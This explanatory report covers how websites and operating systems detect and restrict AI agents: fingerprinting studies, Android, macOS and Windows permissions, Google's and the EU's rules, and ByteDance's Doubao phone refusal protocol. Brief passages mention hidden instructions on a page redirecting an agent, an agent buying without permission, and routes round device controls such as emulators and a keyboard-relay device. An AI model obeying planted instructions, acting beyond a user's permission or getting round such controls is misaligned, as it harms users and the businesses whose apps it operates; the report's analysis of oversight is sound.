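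A platform may also have reasons to tolerate multiple accounts. On an internal slide from 2018, Ticketmaster staff listed five brokers who together controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 concert tickets. Key Investment Group had 3,188 of the accounts, and a broker listed as Reps & Company had 1,074. On the same slide, staff predicted that an eight-ticket limit across the board would have a "serious negative economic impact". The FTC has since sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly for failing to stop brokers from getting around its security measures, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*. In September 2026 a judge let the case against Ticketmaster go ahead, as Bruce Houghton reported in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

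Key Investment Group says it used no bots. It also argues that ticket limits apply to individuals, not companies, and that Ticketmaster knew about its accounts and authorised them, according to Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group*. The US District Court for the District of Maryland, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss the case that April. The judge held that the law applies to "any person", with or without a bot, and left the question of Ticketmaster's consent for later. (The opinion gives 107,265 as the number of tickets, but in the complaint that is the number of purchases.)

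Even a perfect test for software would let through purchases made by people. Elite Events allegedly employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and REPS allegedly hired buyers in the Philippines. According to the FTC, the Elite Events settlement permanently bars the company's owners from using multiple accounts to get around a ticket limit, or paying from an account in anyone else's name. The order applies on any ticket site they use, whereas a site's own limit applies only to the accounts it can connect to them.

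### How agents type and scroll

Counting accounts doesn't show whether a person or a program is using them. In their May 2026 FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by their visits to websites, and compared browser fingerprints with behavioural fingerprints. A browser fingerprint is the combination of browser and device properties that a site can read, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern of a visitor's typing, scrolling and pointer movement.

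The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, putting three keyboards in a shopping basket, and replying to a forum thread with a summary of it. Each visitor got a separate copy of the pages, so the researchers knew who had made each visit. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the tasks. The human visitors were 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times. That would make 504 visits, but the researchers report 546 and don't explain the difference.

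They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They used 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing.

They scored it with a measure called F1. For each class, precision is the share of visits given that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's visits that the classifier found. F1 combines the two:

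F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that identifies every visit by one agent, but is wrong half the time when it names that agent, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, out of a maximum of 1.

Browser fingerprints alone gave an average F1 of about 0.82. Behavioural fingerprints alone gave 0.9994, roughly equivalent to one mistake in 1,500 test visits. The classifier made no mistakes when it used both.

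The score for browser fingerprints was lower largely because the classifier confused agents with one another. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, so it often mistook one for another. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers and the agents did not. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could still share fingerprints in practice. This seems especially likely when an agent works in its user's own browser.

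Behaviour separated people from agents much more clearly. The students averaged 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, and the gaps varied a lot. The agents that pressed keys one at a time averaged between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude normally filled in a whole field in one step and typed only when the task told it to.

The agents scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled continuously. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the item they needed, probably because they could read its position from the page's code. Others, including Claude and Atlas, scrolled down in short bursts, as if checking each new view. People generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, except for ChatGPT Agent, which scrolled further and for longer than people did. None of the agents moved the pointer across the page between clicks, so it appeared directly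 at the next target.

Cloudflare caught only one agent, Manus, which is on its list of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because it identifies itself. They tested only Cloudflare's free service, so the result may not apply to the bot detection that large companies buy. FP-Agent also had an advantage because it was trained on the same agents and pages.

### What a perfect score on 109 visits can show

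The test set holds a fifth of the 546 human visits, or about 109. Even if a detector mistakes none of these visits for an agent's, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in 109 independent visits is (1 − *p*)^109, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.7%.

Even with a false-alarm rate as low as 2.7%, most of the visitors a busy shop flags as agents could be people. Suppose the shop has a million sessions, agents make up 1% of them, and the detector catches all 10,000. If it also flags 0.1% of the 990,000 human sessions, that adds 990 false alarms, and 91% of its flags are correct. At 2.7%, it adds 26,730 false alarms, and only about 27% of its flags are correct.

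| False-alarm rate | Correct flags if agents are 1% of sessions | Correct flags if agents are 10% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 2.7% | 27% | 80% |

Flags become more reliable as agents become more common, even if the detector stays the same. The 2.7% false-alarm rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. But showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human visits without a false alarm.

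The calculation also treats the 109 visits as independent, which they probably were not. Each student made about ten visits, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all of a student's visits in either the training set or the test set. If they divided the visits at random, nearly every student in the test set was also in the training set. The classifier may then have learned the habits of these 56 students, and its score would be a poor estimate of how well it classifies new people.

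The researchers tested the classifier on each task after training it on the other two. With behaviour alone, the F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on the shopping task and 0.63 on the flight booking task. With browser fingerprints included, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop therefore could not rely on a behavioural detector trained on another site's pages, and would probably have to retrain its own after a redesign.

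Detection by behaviour alone was also slow. It needed about three minutes of observation to reach its best score, and the agents typically finished each task within that time, so a shop might identify an agent only after it had placed the order. Adding the browser fingerprint cut the observation time to about a minute.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The classifier can identify only seven agents and can't recognise a new one as a separate kind. Undergraduates are a narrow sample of internet users, and the three tasks leave out actions such as dragging and dropping. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the experiment, apparently because OpenAI had updated the product. The researchers found no sign that the agents were trying to hide, and expect detection to become harder as agents behave more like people.

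### Telling one agent from another

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested a similar idea with more kinds of evidence. They compared six agents, three traditional web crawlers and 30 people. Besides behaviour, they recorded the timing of requests, the headers the browser sent with them, and how it set up an encrypted connection.

Behaviour alone identified every agent and person correctly. The F1 score was 0.74 using connection data and 0.79 using headers. Neither could reliably separate the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which looked nearly identical in both. The crawlers were easy to spot from the network data because they don't use an ordinary browser.

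Their test appears to have separated the people used for training from those used for testing better than FP-Agent did. They repeatedly trained the classifier on 29 sessions of each kind and tested it on the remaining one, and each person contributed only one session. But making no errors on 30 people is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. All 30 used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected the participants' privacy but made the human network data more uniform than it would be on a real site.

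The test pages may also partly explain the perfect score for behaviour. Kang and colleagues designed them to expose differences between agents. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked it. Four agents skipped the last page in every trial, and the classifier's data included which pages a visitor had opened. A real shop has no fixed list of pages that every customer should visit. The researchers say that accuracy may vary with site design.

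Detection was weaker early on, with the combined evidence giving an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests. Kang and colleagues suggest placing a page with nothing sensitive at the entrance to a site, so that the operator can observe visitors there before showing them anything more valuable.

Wang and colleagues saw no pointer movement between clicks from any agent, while Kang and colleagues recorded the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents moving the pointer from one target to the next. The two studies tested different products. For Claude, one tested the Chrome extension and the other tested Anthropic's computer-use tool. A fingerprint that works for one Claude product may therefore miss another, and a site would have to keep collecting examples as providers release new products.

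Even a reliable fingerprint identifies only the product. If fifty accounts all behave like the same agent, a ticket seller can't tell from this whether they belong to one broker or to fifty fans who use the same assistant. It could limit all of that agent's visits together, but then the fans would have to share one allowance. To enforce a limit per person, it would still have to find out who controls each account.

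### People who use assistive tools

Some people are likely to set off a behavioural detector every time they visit. A person who dictates text may enter a whole sentence at once, much like an agent that pastes. Someone who uses a screen reader often moves between buttons with the keyboard and may never move the pointer. Such users could easily resemble agents on the two most important features in FP-Agent's combined classifier, which were whether the visitor had pasted text and how much the curvature of the pointer's path varied.

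Neither group of researchers reports testing people who use assistive tools, so these studies don't show how many of them a detector would flag. A low overall false-alarm rate could hide a serious problem for these people. Suppose that 1% of the human sessions in the shop example involve assistive tools, and that the detector flags all of those sessions and no other human ones. Its false-alarm rate is only 1%, but it wrongly flags 9,900 sessions, nearly as many as the 10,000 agent sessions it catches. Customers who use assistive tools are then flagged on every visit and account for almost half of all flags.

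The harm from mistaking a customer for an agent depends on how the shop responds. If it asks for a code from the customer's phone, most people lose a few seconds. If it shows a CAPTCHA, it may shut out the people it misjudged, and if it closes the account, they lose access altogether. A shop could reduce the risk by measuring false alarms separately for people who use assistive tools before it lets the detector block anyone. That wouldn't help disabled customers who rely on an agent, because the detector is correct when it flags them.

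The browser doesn't report which program on the device sent a click, so a website can only infer the source from the click's timing and position. The operating system is better placed to identify the program, because screen readers, dictation software and agents on the user's device all depend on it for access to other programs.

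## Operating-system permissions for reading the screen and sending input

A program has to go through the operating system to see another program's window or press its buttons, and the system can ask the user first, refuse, or keep a record. The system mostly can't tell what a click will do, so a permission that lets an agent open a message usually also lets it send money.

### Three ways into another Android app

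Android normally keeps apps apart, so that one app can't see another's window or tap its buttons. It makes three main exceptions.

On Android, an accessibility service is a program that can read the text and buttons on the screen and press those buttons for the user. Google created these services for tools such as screen readers. Because they can both read the screen and send input, they are the obvious choice for an independent developer building an agent. The user turns the service on in the phone's settings, after a warning, and that one decision covers nearly every app. Other apps can check which accessibility services are running. Since Android 14, app developers can also mark a button or field as sensitive, so that only services that declare themselves accessibility tools can read or press it.

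Screen capture lets a program read the screen but not tap anything on it. The user must agree each time a program starts capturing. On Android 15, an app can receive a notification when its window is being recorded. An app can also blank its window in the capture by setting the flag that banking and streaming apps use.

The third route is a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program insert taps and keystrokes into any app. Users can't grant it to an app they download. Android reserves it for system software that the phone's manufacturer has signed with its own key, and for developer tools connected to the phone. ByteDance relied on it for the Doubao phone. An inserted tap generally reaches the app as an ordinary tap, with no indication of which program sent it.

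An Android app can also use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether other running apps are able to capture the screen or control the device. A bank could use the result to decide whether to hide its transfer page. But the result doesn't show whether those apps have done either, and it leaves out accessibility tools that Google has verified.

### Google's rules for other companies' agents

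Google Play, the main Android app store, bans most agents from using Android's accessibility API. Google's policy *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still run fixed scripts. For example, an app may silence the phone whenever the calendar shows a meeting, because a person wrote that rule in advance, but it may not plan and carry out a taxi booking on its own.

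Google (2025) announced this wording as a clarification of existing rules. It argued that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The new wording took effect on January 28, 2026.

The ban is a store policy, so Google enforces it by rejecting or removing apps. A user who installs an agent from somewhere else can still turn on its accessibility service. Google has been working on a technical barrier in Advanced Protection, an optional mode with stricter security. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* reports that, in this test version, the mode blocks every app that isn't classified as an accessibility tool from using accessibility services. Android Authority reported that in an earlier test build, the mode also revoked permissions users had already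 granted. The limit affects launchers and simple automation tools as well as agents.

Google had already tried in 2017 to restrict accessibility services, giving developers 30 days to stop using them for purposes other than accessibility, but it then paused the plan to consider "responsible and innovative" uses, according to Android Police (2017).

### How Gemini operates apps

In March 2026, less than three months after the new wording took effect, Google's own assistant, Gemini, began to operate other companies' apps. It uses a part of Android called Computer Control, so it doesn't need the accessibility route. *Android Computer Control*, Google's guide for developers, describes this feature as open to assistants that the manufacturer installs on the phone. Such an assistant needs a privileged permission that a downloaded app can't get.

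The assistant asks Android for a session with up to six named apps. The first time it tries to use an app, Android shows the user a permission dialog. If the user agrees, Android runs the app on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant can take screenshots and send taps, swipes and text. The assistant can hand the app back to the user at any point, for example to let them confirm a payment.

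According to utzcoz (2026), a developer who analysed Android's published source code, an agent's tap is a press and release with no delay between them, and its swipe moves in 11 steps at 50-millisecond intervals. People tap and swipe less regularly, so an app that records touches might be able to recognise an agent by its timing, much as websites can recognise one by its typing. Google could make the movements less regular in an update.

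Google also decides in which apps Gemini may use this ability. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google's servers send phones a list of permitted apps. On November 12, 2026, the list for the stable version of Android 17 had 114 entries, and test phones received 20 more. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a modified copy doesn't qualify. In India, Gemini could order from the food-delivery app Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy, which was not on the list. Gemini couldn't directly operate Microsoft Word or Outlook, even though both were on the list.

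App developers have no clear way to stop an assistant from automating their app. As of May 2026, Google's guide says that developers need to make no changes for an assistant to use their app, and that an assistant may choose to limit which apps it automates, but it describes no setting that lets a developer refuse. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* lists Computer Control under the heading that the preinstalled assistant "is in control". Google presents this to developers as a benefit, on the grounds that Gemini brings them customers without any engineering work. A developer who objects could ask Google to take the app off the list, or try to blank the app's windows, which would also stop customers from taking screenshots.

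Employers have more control. Android Enterprise, Google's service for business phones, lets company administrators turn off AI automation entirely on devices they manage. An agent in the personal part of an employee's phone can't operate apps in the work part.

Users can choose between "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Google also sets a rate limit on the agent by capping the number of automated requests a user can make each day. The shop whose app the agent uses does not set this limit. If Gemini has an official connection to an app, it uses that instead of the screen.

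Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promised per-app automation switches during 2026, and a record of which apps each assistant had used in the past 24 hours. By August, a test version of Android had an "Agents" page among its privacy controls, but Android Authority found the page empty.

### Permissions on a Mac or PC

On a Mac, an agent that works from screenshots needs two permissions. Screen recording lets it see other programs' windows, and accessibility lets it control them with clicks and keystrokes. The user grants each permission to a specific program in the system settings, and newer versions of macOS periodically ask whether a program should keep its access to the screen. But macOS doesn't ask which programs the agent may control, so an agent with the accessibility permission can click in the user's email as well as in a calculator.

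Windows has traditionally required fewer permissions. An ordinary desktop program can take screenshots and send clicks to other ordinary programs without any prompt. But Windows stops ordinary programs from sending input to programs that run with administrator rights, and it normally shows the request for those rights on a separate screen that other programs can't click.

In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a different approach, the agent workspace. Each agent gets its own Windows account and a separate desktop, where it can work while the user does something else. The feature launched as an experimental preview, off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. The agent's account has limited rights, and Windows can log its actions separately from the user's. Companies already used this kind of control for software robots. It determines which files and programs the agent can open,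 but not what the agent does inside a program.

Anthropic adds limits of its own for each application. When it launched computer use in its Claude desktop app in March 2026, as a preview for Macs, Claude had to ask before using each program, and the answer normally lasted for one session. The type of program determines how much Claude can do:

- In browsers and trading platforms, Claude can look at the window but can't click or type.
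- In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll but can't type, which keeps it from entering commands there.
- In most other programs, it can click, type and drag.

Claude's other tools, for browsing and running commands, have their own permissions. The limits are more precise than anything macOS offers, but Anthropic's software enforces them. macOS itself allows Claude to control every program, so a bug in Anthropic's checks would leave only the broader macOS permission in place.

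### What "may click" covers

The operating system detects that an agent tapped a certain point on the screen. In a banking app, a tap at that point might open last month's statement, and on the next page the same tap might confirm a £500 transfer. The system can sometimes read the button's label, but a label such as "Continue" doesn't show that the tap will transfer money. The bank's server receives the transfer details, but these normally don't show that an agent made the tap.

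API scopes avoid this problem because the platform defines the actions, so a customer can let a program read transactions but not make payments.

Android has a similar option called AppFunctions, which lets an app offer an assistant specific functions, such as creating a note or finding photos. The developer chooses the functions and can switch each one off. The system checks the assistant's access before every call, and utzcoz found that it keeps a record for seven days. In the code utzcoz examined, though, the user grants an assistant access to the whole app, not to individual functions. If a messaging app offers separate functions for reading and sending messages, the user can't allow only reading unless the app provides its own setting.

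| Control | Smallest thing it can allow | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Android accessibility service | One program, in nearly every app | Android |
| macOS accessibility permission | One program, in every app | macOS |
| Windows agent account | The files and programs open to that account | Windows |
| Android Computer Control | One assistant, in named apps | Android |
| Claude's per-application limits | Looking, clicking or full control in one app | Anthropic's software |
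| AppFunctions | The functions an app offers, to one assistant | Android and the app |
| API scopes | A named kind of action on one customer's account | The platform's server |

Limiting an agent to certain apps still helps. An agent that can open only a grocery app can't read the user's email, even if someone hides an instruction to do so on a product page. But it can change the delivery address or order 40 melons, and no permission in the first four rows would prevent that.

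### Do people read the prompts?

Agent providers try to fill this gap by asking the user before a risky action. Google says that Gemini may hand control to the user for passwords, payment details and final purchases, and that it is meant to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. But Gemini has to recognise these moments itself. On its help page, Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes Gemini could make, and tells users that they are responsible for what it does.

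Even when a prompt appears, the user may not read it. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people responded to the list of permissions that Android then showed before users installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In a survey of 308 Android users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Users saw the list before they had tried the app, when it was hard to judge why the app needed a permission. The dialog that Computer Control shows before an assistant first uses an app has some of the same weakness, because the user agrees before knowing what the assistant will do there.

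Other warnings have worked better. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but in Chrome they clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption certificate. A warning's design and how often it appears when nothing is wrong both seem to affect whether people heed it.

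Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves nearly every request gets little practice at spotting one that should be refused.

An agent that asked before each of the fifteen steps in a grocery order would train its user to tap "Allow" automatically. A single pause at checkout is more likely to get the user's attention. Showing the shop's own checkout page, as Gemini's handover does, helps because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. In Siddiqui's test, Gemini found the restaurant and the dish, chose the portion size, added a free dessert and then left the payment to the user, who could still have seen a mistake in the basket. A pause at checkout does not protect private messages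 that the agent has already read.

### Disabled users and rival assistants

Any limit on the accessibility route affects people who depend on it. Google's policy accommodates them by letting verified accessibility tools act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. A company could therefore build an agent for people who can't use a touchscreen. But Google says a voice assistant for the general public does not qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. A disabled person who wants to use the same agent as everyone else needs Google to approve it by another route, or has to use Gemini instead.

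Loosening the rule would also carry risks. Malware that steals from banking apps has long used accessibility permissions, which let it read a balance and press "Send" without the owner's help. An exemption for any app that claims to help disabled people would be easy to abuse, so Google checks what a tool is for and who uses it.

Rival AI companies have a different complaint, which is that Google keeps their agents off the accessibility route while its own assistant uses a better one. When 9to5Google found the new "Screen automation" permission in a test version of Android 16, only the Google app could receive it. Google's security argument may be sound, but it also serves Google's interests, and a competitor can't easily separate the security reasons from the self-interested ones.

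The European Commission took up this complaint under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest platforms open certain features to competitors. It started proceedings on January 27, 2026 and published draft measures in April. Apple (2026) objected that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", partly by letting assistants act in other apps. Apple has an interest in resisting because the same law applies to its phones.

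The European Commission adopted its final decision on July 16. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 Android features, including screen automation through Computer Control, to other companies' AI services, free of charge and on terms as good as Gemini's. Google must deliver most of the changes with Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027. The decision is binding, but this type of proceeding doesn't lead to fines, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

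Google may require rival assistants to meet security and privacy standards for screen automation and four other sensitive features. It must publish the final terms of this certification programme by May 1, 2027, and each application should get an answer within four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that Google approves those certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to check than whether an API works.

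Some form of certification is reasonable for software that can press any button in a user's apps. The weakness is that a competitor runs the certification. Europe's open banking rules avoid this problem because the banks don't issue the certificates.

The decision gives less attention to the companies whose apps the agents will use. The Commission says that both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available through structured connections such as AppFunctions, but it mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. If Google implements it that way, several companies' assistants could operate in a European shop's app without the shop having agreed to any of them.

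On September 28, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. Filing a case doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

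### Agents outside the user's device

These permissions don't apply to cloud agents, so a shop whose app blocks every agent on Android may still receive orders from a cloud agent through its website. Google's Gemini Agent, for example, carries out tasks in a live web browser and is separate from the phone's screen automation.

The owner of a machine can also grant an agent any permission. Schmid's *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* shows developers how to connect a Google model to an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The model looks at a screenshot and proposes a tap or swipe, and the developer's own code carries it out. On an emulator, no phone manufacturer can withhold the permission to inject input events.

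Even a locked-down computer accepts a keyboard and a monitor. A small device can plug in as both, send the screen image to an agent on another machine, and relay the agent's keystrokes back. The operating system will treat those keystrokes as if a person had typed them.

An Android app can request attestation that it is running on a genuine, unmodified phone, as many banking apps do. This excludes most emulators but not an assistant that the manufacturer built into the phone.

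## The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose built-in assistant could operate other companies' apps. Within days, some of China's largest apps logged out the phone's users or restricted the phone. When ByteDance launched a consumer version nine months later, it gave every app developer a way to refuse the assistant access. By October 22, 2026, ByteDance's list of refusals had 166 entries.

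### The first phone

The Nubia M153 went on sale on December 1, 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), but only to developers and people in the industry (Lv, Li and Zheng, *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*). Its assistant, called Doubao like ByteDance's chatbot, could book a taxi or reply to messages. If a user asked for the best price on a product, Doubao opened one shopping app after another, searched each and ordered from the cheapest.

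ZTE built the operating system and passed its system permissions on to ByteDance, according to the newspaper report *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). One of these permissions, INJECT_EVENTS, let Doubao insert taps into any app.

On December 3, several users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment after Doubao tried to run it. Many people in China rely on WeChat, which Tencent owns, for payments and bookings as well as messages. The apps of two large state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone. Users of several apps, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, had failed logins, repeated CAPTCHAs or crashes, according to 极客公园's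 *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026).

WeChat said it had taken no specific action, and that users might have triggered existing security controls. That is plausible, because a system built to catch hijacked accounts could react to inserted taps without anyone at Tencent writing a rule about Doubao. This explanation also spared Tencent from saying whether it objected to the agent.

ByteDance's Doubao team replied on the social network Weibo that no hacking was involved. They said the assistant could operate the phone only after the user had authorised it, and would not make payments or complete identity checks for the user. They also promised not to store screen content in the cloud for training. By this account the user had agreed to the assistant's actions, but WeChat and the banks had not. Sacks writes that the banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

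Users also worried about privacy. In a widely shared video that was later removed, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. ByteDance's promise about training did not cover this, because a company can copy data between a customer's devices without training a model on it.

On December 5 the Doubao team limited the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity, such as daily check-ins. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) calls this a step back. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (Yan, 2026), a magazine article favourable to ByteDance, says that 90% of frequently used apps gradually came to support the assistant. That figure may include apps that just did not block the assistant, because developers still had no formal way to agree or refuse.

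### How an app can refuse

ByteDance launched the consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on September 14, 2026. The first phone to include it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) notes that screen operation was still a beta feature. The release also included the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules through which an app can declare to the phone what an agent may do in it.

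A developer can set limits for the whole app, for particular pages or for particular kinds of action. Zhang (2026), in *阿宝、小微和豆包*, a legal commentary, counts seven options:

- blocking the agent from the entire app
- blocking it from specified pages
- forbidding screenshots or simulated input
- forbidding changes to content
- restricting publication
- restricting deletion
- restricting the collection of rewards, such as coupons

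A social network could therefore let Doubao search posts but not publish any. Developers can build these rules into the app or answer an email from ByteDance. The two methods count equally, according to 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议*.

ByteDance's own description of the protocol appears in 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026). Suppose a user tells Doubao to delete all their old posts from a social network that forbids agents to delete anything. The request would go roughly like this:

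1. The app's declaration is already on the phone as a policy that software can read.
2. Before Doubao acts, the system checks which agent is asking.
3. A policy module considers four things together: the agent's identity, the system's own security rules, the app's declaration and the user's authorisation.
4. The module reaches one decision. Here the user has agreed but the app has not, so the answer is no.
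5. The system enforces the decision at the points where an agent gets its abilities, which presumably include screen capture and the insertion of taps.
6. The system records which agent made the request, when, on which page and for what action, along with the policy that applied and the result.

The fifth step matters because a language model can misread an instruction or follow text that an attacker has hidden on a page. If ByteDance had only told the model not to delete posts, the model might still press the button after such an error. When the system does not carry out the tap, the error has no effect.

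This works best for simple rules. The system can detect which app is open, so it can easily keep Doubao out of WeChat entirely. A ban on deletion is harder to enforce because the system often can't determine what a tap will do. Something has to classify the tap as a deletion, and if the agent does that, the rule still depends partly on the agent.

The log could show whether the assistant or the owner pressed a button, which was hard to tell on the first phone. It would help a bank investigate a disputed transfer only if the bank could see the log and trusted the company that kept it.

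### What happens if a developer says nothing

For the first 30 days, Doubao could operate only the phone's system apps, apps from ZTE and ByteDance, and apps from other companies that had agreed, with the ride-hailing service Caocao among the early participants. The rule also covered the older M153, whose owners suddenly lost functions they had used for months. Yan quotes users who had become so accustomed to ordering taxis and takeaways through the assistant that doing it by hand felt strange.

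When that period ended on October 14, ByteDance began giving its assistant access to apps that had not refused, gradually and by level of risk. Developers can still refuse at any time, and ByteDance says it will respond within three working days, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*.

Tencent has lawyers who follow such announcements, but a small developer may never have read ByteDance's email and will still count as not having refused. Zhang questions whether Chinese law supports treating silence as consent. Under Article 140 of the Civil Code, silence expresses a person's intention only if the law says so, the parties have agreed to it, or it fits their past dealings. Zhang thinks ByteDance's position depends on whether it gave enough notice, whether refusing burdens the developer, and whether automation helps or harms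 the app.

Zhang does not think the protocol treats silence as full consent, because access opens gradually and developers can still withdraw. The objection also assumes that ByteDance needs the app's consent, which many Chinese legal scholars deny.

### Who refused

The number of refusals grew during October 14. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 that morning, including 65 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates. Luo (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单*, reported 153 by the afternoon, and 中国宁波网 reported 155 that night, with Tencent's share up to 66. Another 14 apps belonged to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to the food delivery company Meituan. Luo notes that ByteDance marked the Tencent and Alibaba lists "including but not limited to", so even the full count may be too low.

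凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), published on October 22, gives the latest count of apps on the Doubao phone's "refusal list" as 166. It reports 22 names that were not on the earlier list of 151, including Air China, the fitness app Keep and the audio app Ximalaya. The total rose by only 15, apparently because ByteDance had merged the financial apps into a single entry.

ByteDance also now restricts the assistant in all financial apps, including banking, payment and lending apps, on its own initiative. Previously, it waited for each app to agree or refuse. 凤凰网 attributes the change to the high risks in finance and possibly to concern about regulators.

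界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* explains that when a spoken request reaches a step in an app that has refused Doubao, the user has to complete that step by hand. The 166 apps that refused are a tiny share of the millions of phone apps, but many are near the top of the download charts, including WeChat, Taobao, Alipay, Meituan, the shopping app Pinduoduo and the map app Amap. A user who asks Doubao to find a restaurant, message a friend and book a table will probably have to do much of it themselves.

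ByteDance's list doesn't include reasons for the refusals. 极客公园 suggests that companies refuse if they depend on people opening their home page and staying there, while those that care mainly about completed orders are more willing to wait and see. The carmakers BYD and Nio fit this pattern, since their apps control cars and were not on the list. The video services iQiyi and Bilibili fit it less well, because they also depend on viewers' time but had not refused by October 17. The retailer JD.com and another video service, Mango TV, had not refused by then either, though Mango TV joined the list within the week.

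The list also includes several of ByteDance's AI competitors, such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) points out that these companies have their own users to protect. If Doubao could type questions into DeepSeek and read the answers, people would have less reason to open DeepSeek themselves.

### Alipay's and WeChat's own agents

Alipay and WeChat, which both refused Doubao, introduced their own agents in June 2026. These agents mainly work with mini-programs, small apps inside Alipay or WeChat that let people order coffee or pay an electricity bill. Zhang compares how the two companies obtain consent.

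Alipay's agent, Abao, uses a direct connection if a merchant has built one. If not, it reads the mini-program's screen and simulates taps, much as Doubao does. Merchants are therefore open to Abao by default, and have to opt out or rebuild their services to avoid screen reading. Users who switch to the AI version of Alipay give Abao access by default to all mini-program services and to their bills and orders. They can withdraw these permissions one at a time in the settings, though Zhang expects that most won't. Abao still asks for separate confirmation before making a payment or handling medical-insurance matters.

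WeChat's agent, Xiaowei, works only with mini-programs whose developers have opted in. Developers can either let WeChat work out from their existing pages what the agent can do or define those functions themselves. The user must also give permission, and access to data from other services is off by default. Xiaowei can prepare an order, but the user has to enter a password or scan a fingerprint to pay. Users can set spending limits on a separate card for the agent. Xiaowei will help write a post but won't publish it or send messages to large groups.

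| | Alipay's Abao | WeChat's Xiaowei | Doubao on the NaviX Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a business does nothing | The agent may read its screen and tap | The agent stays out | The agent stayed out for 30 days and may now enter gradually |
| What the user must do | Switch to the AI version, which opens all services | Allow access to services | Authorise the assistant |
| What the agent leaves to the user | Confirming payments and medical-insurance matters | Payments, posts and group messages | Payments and identity checks |

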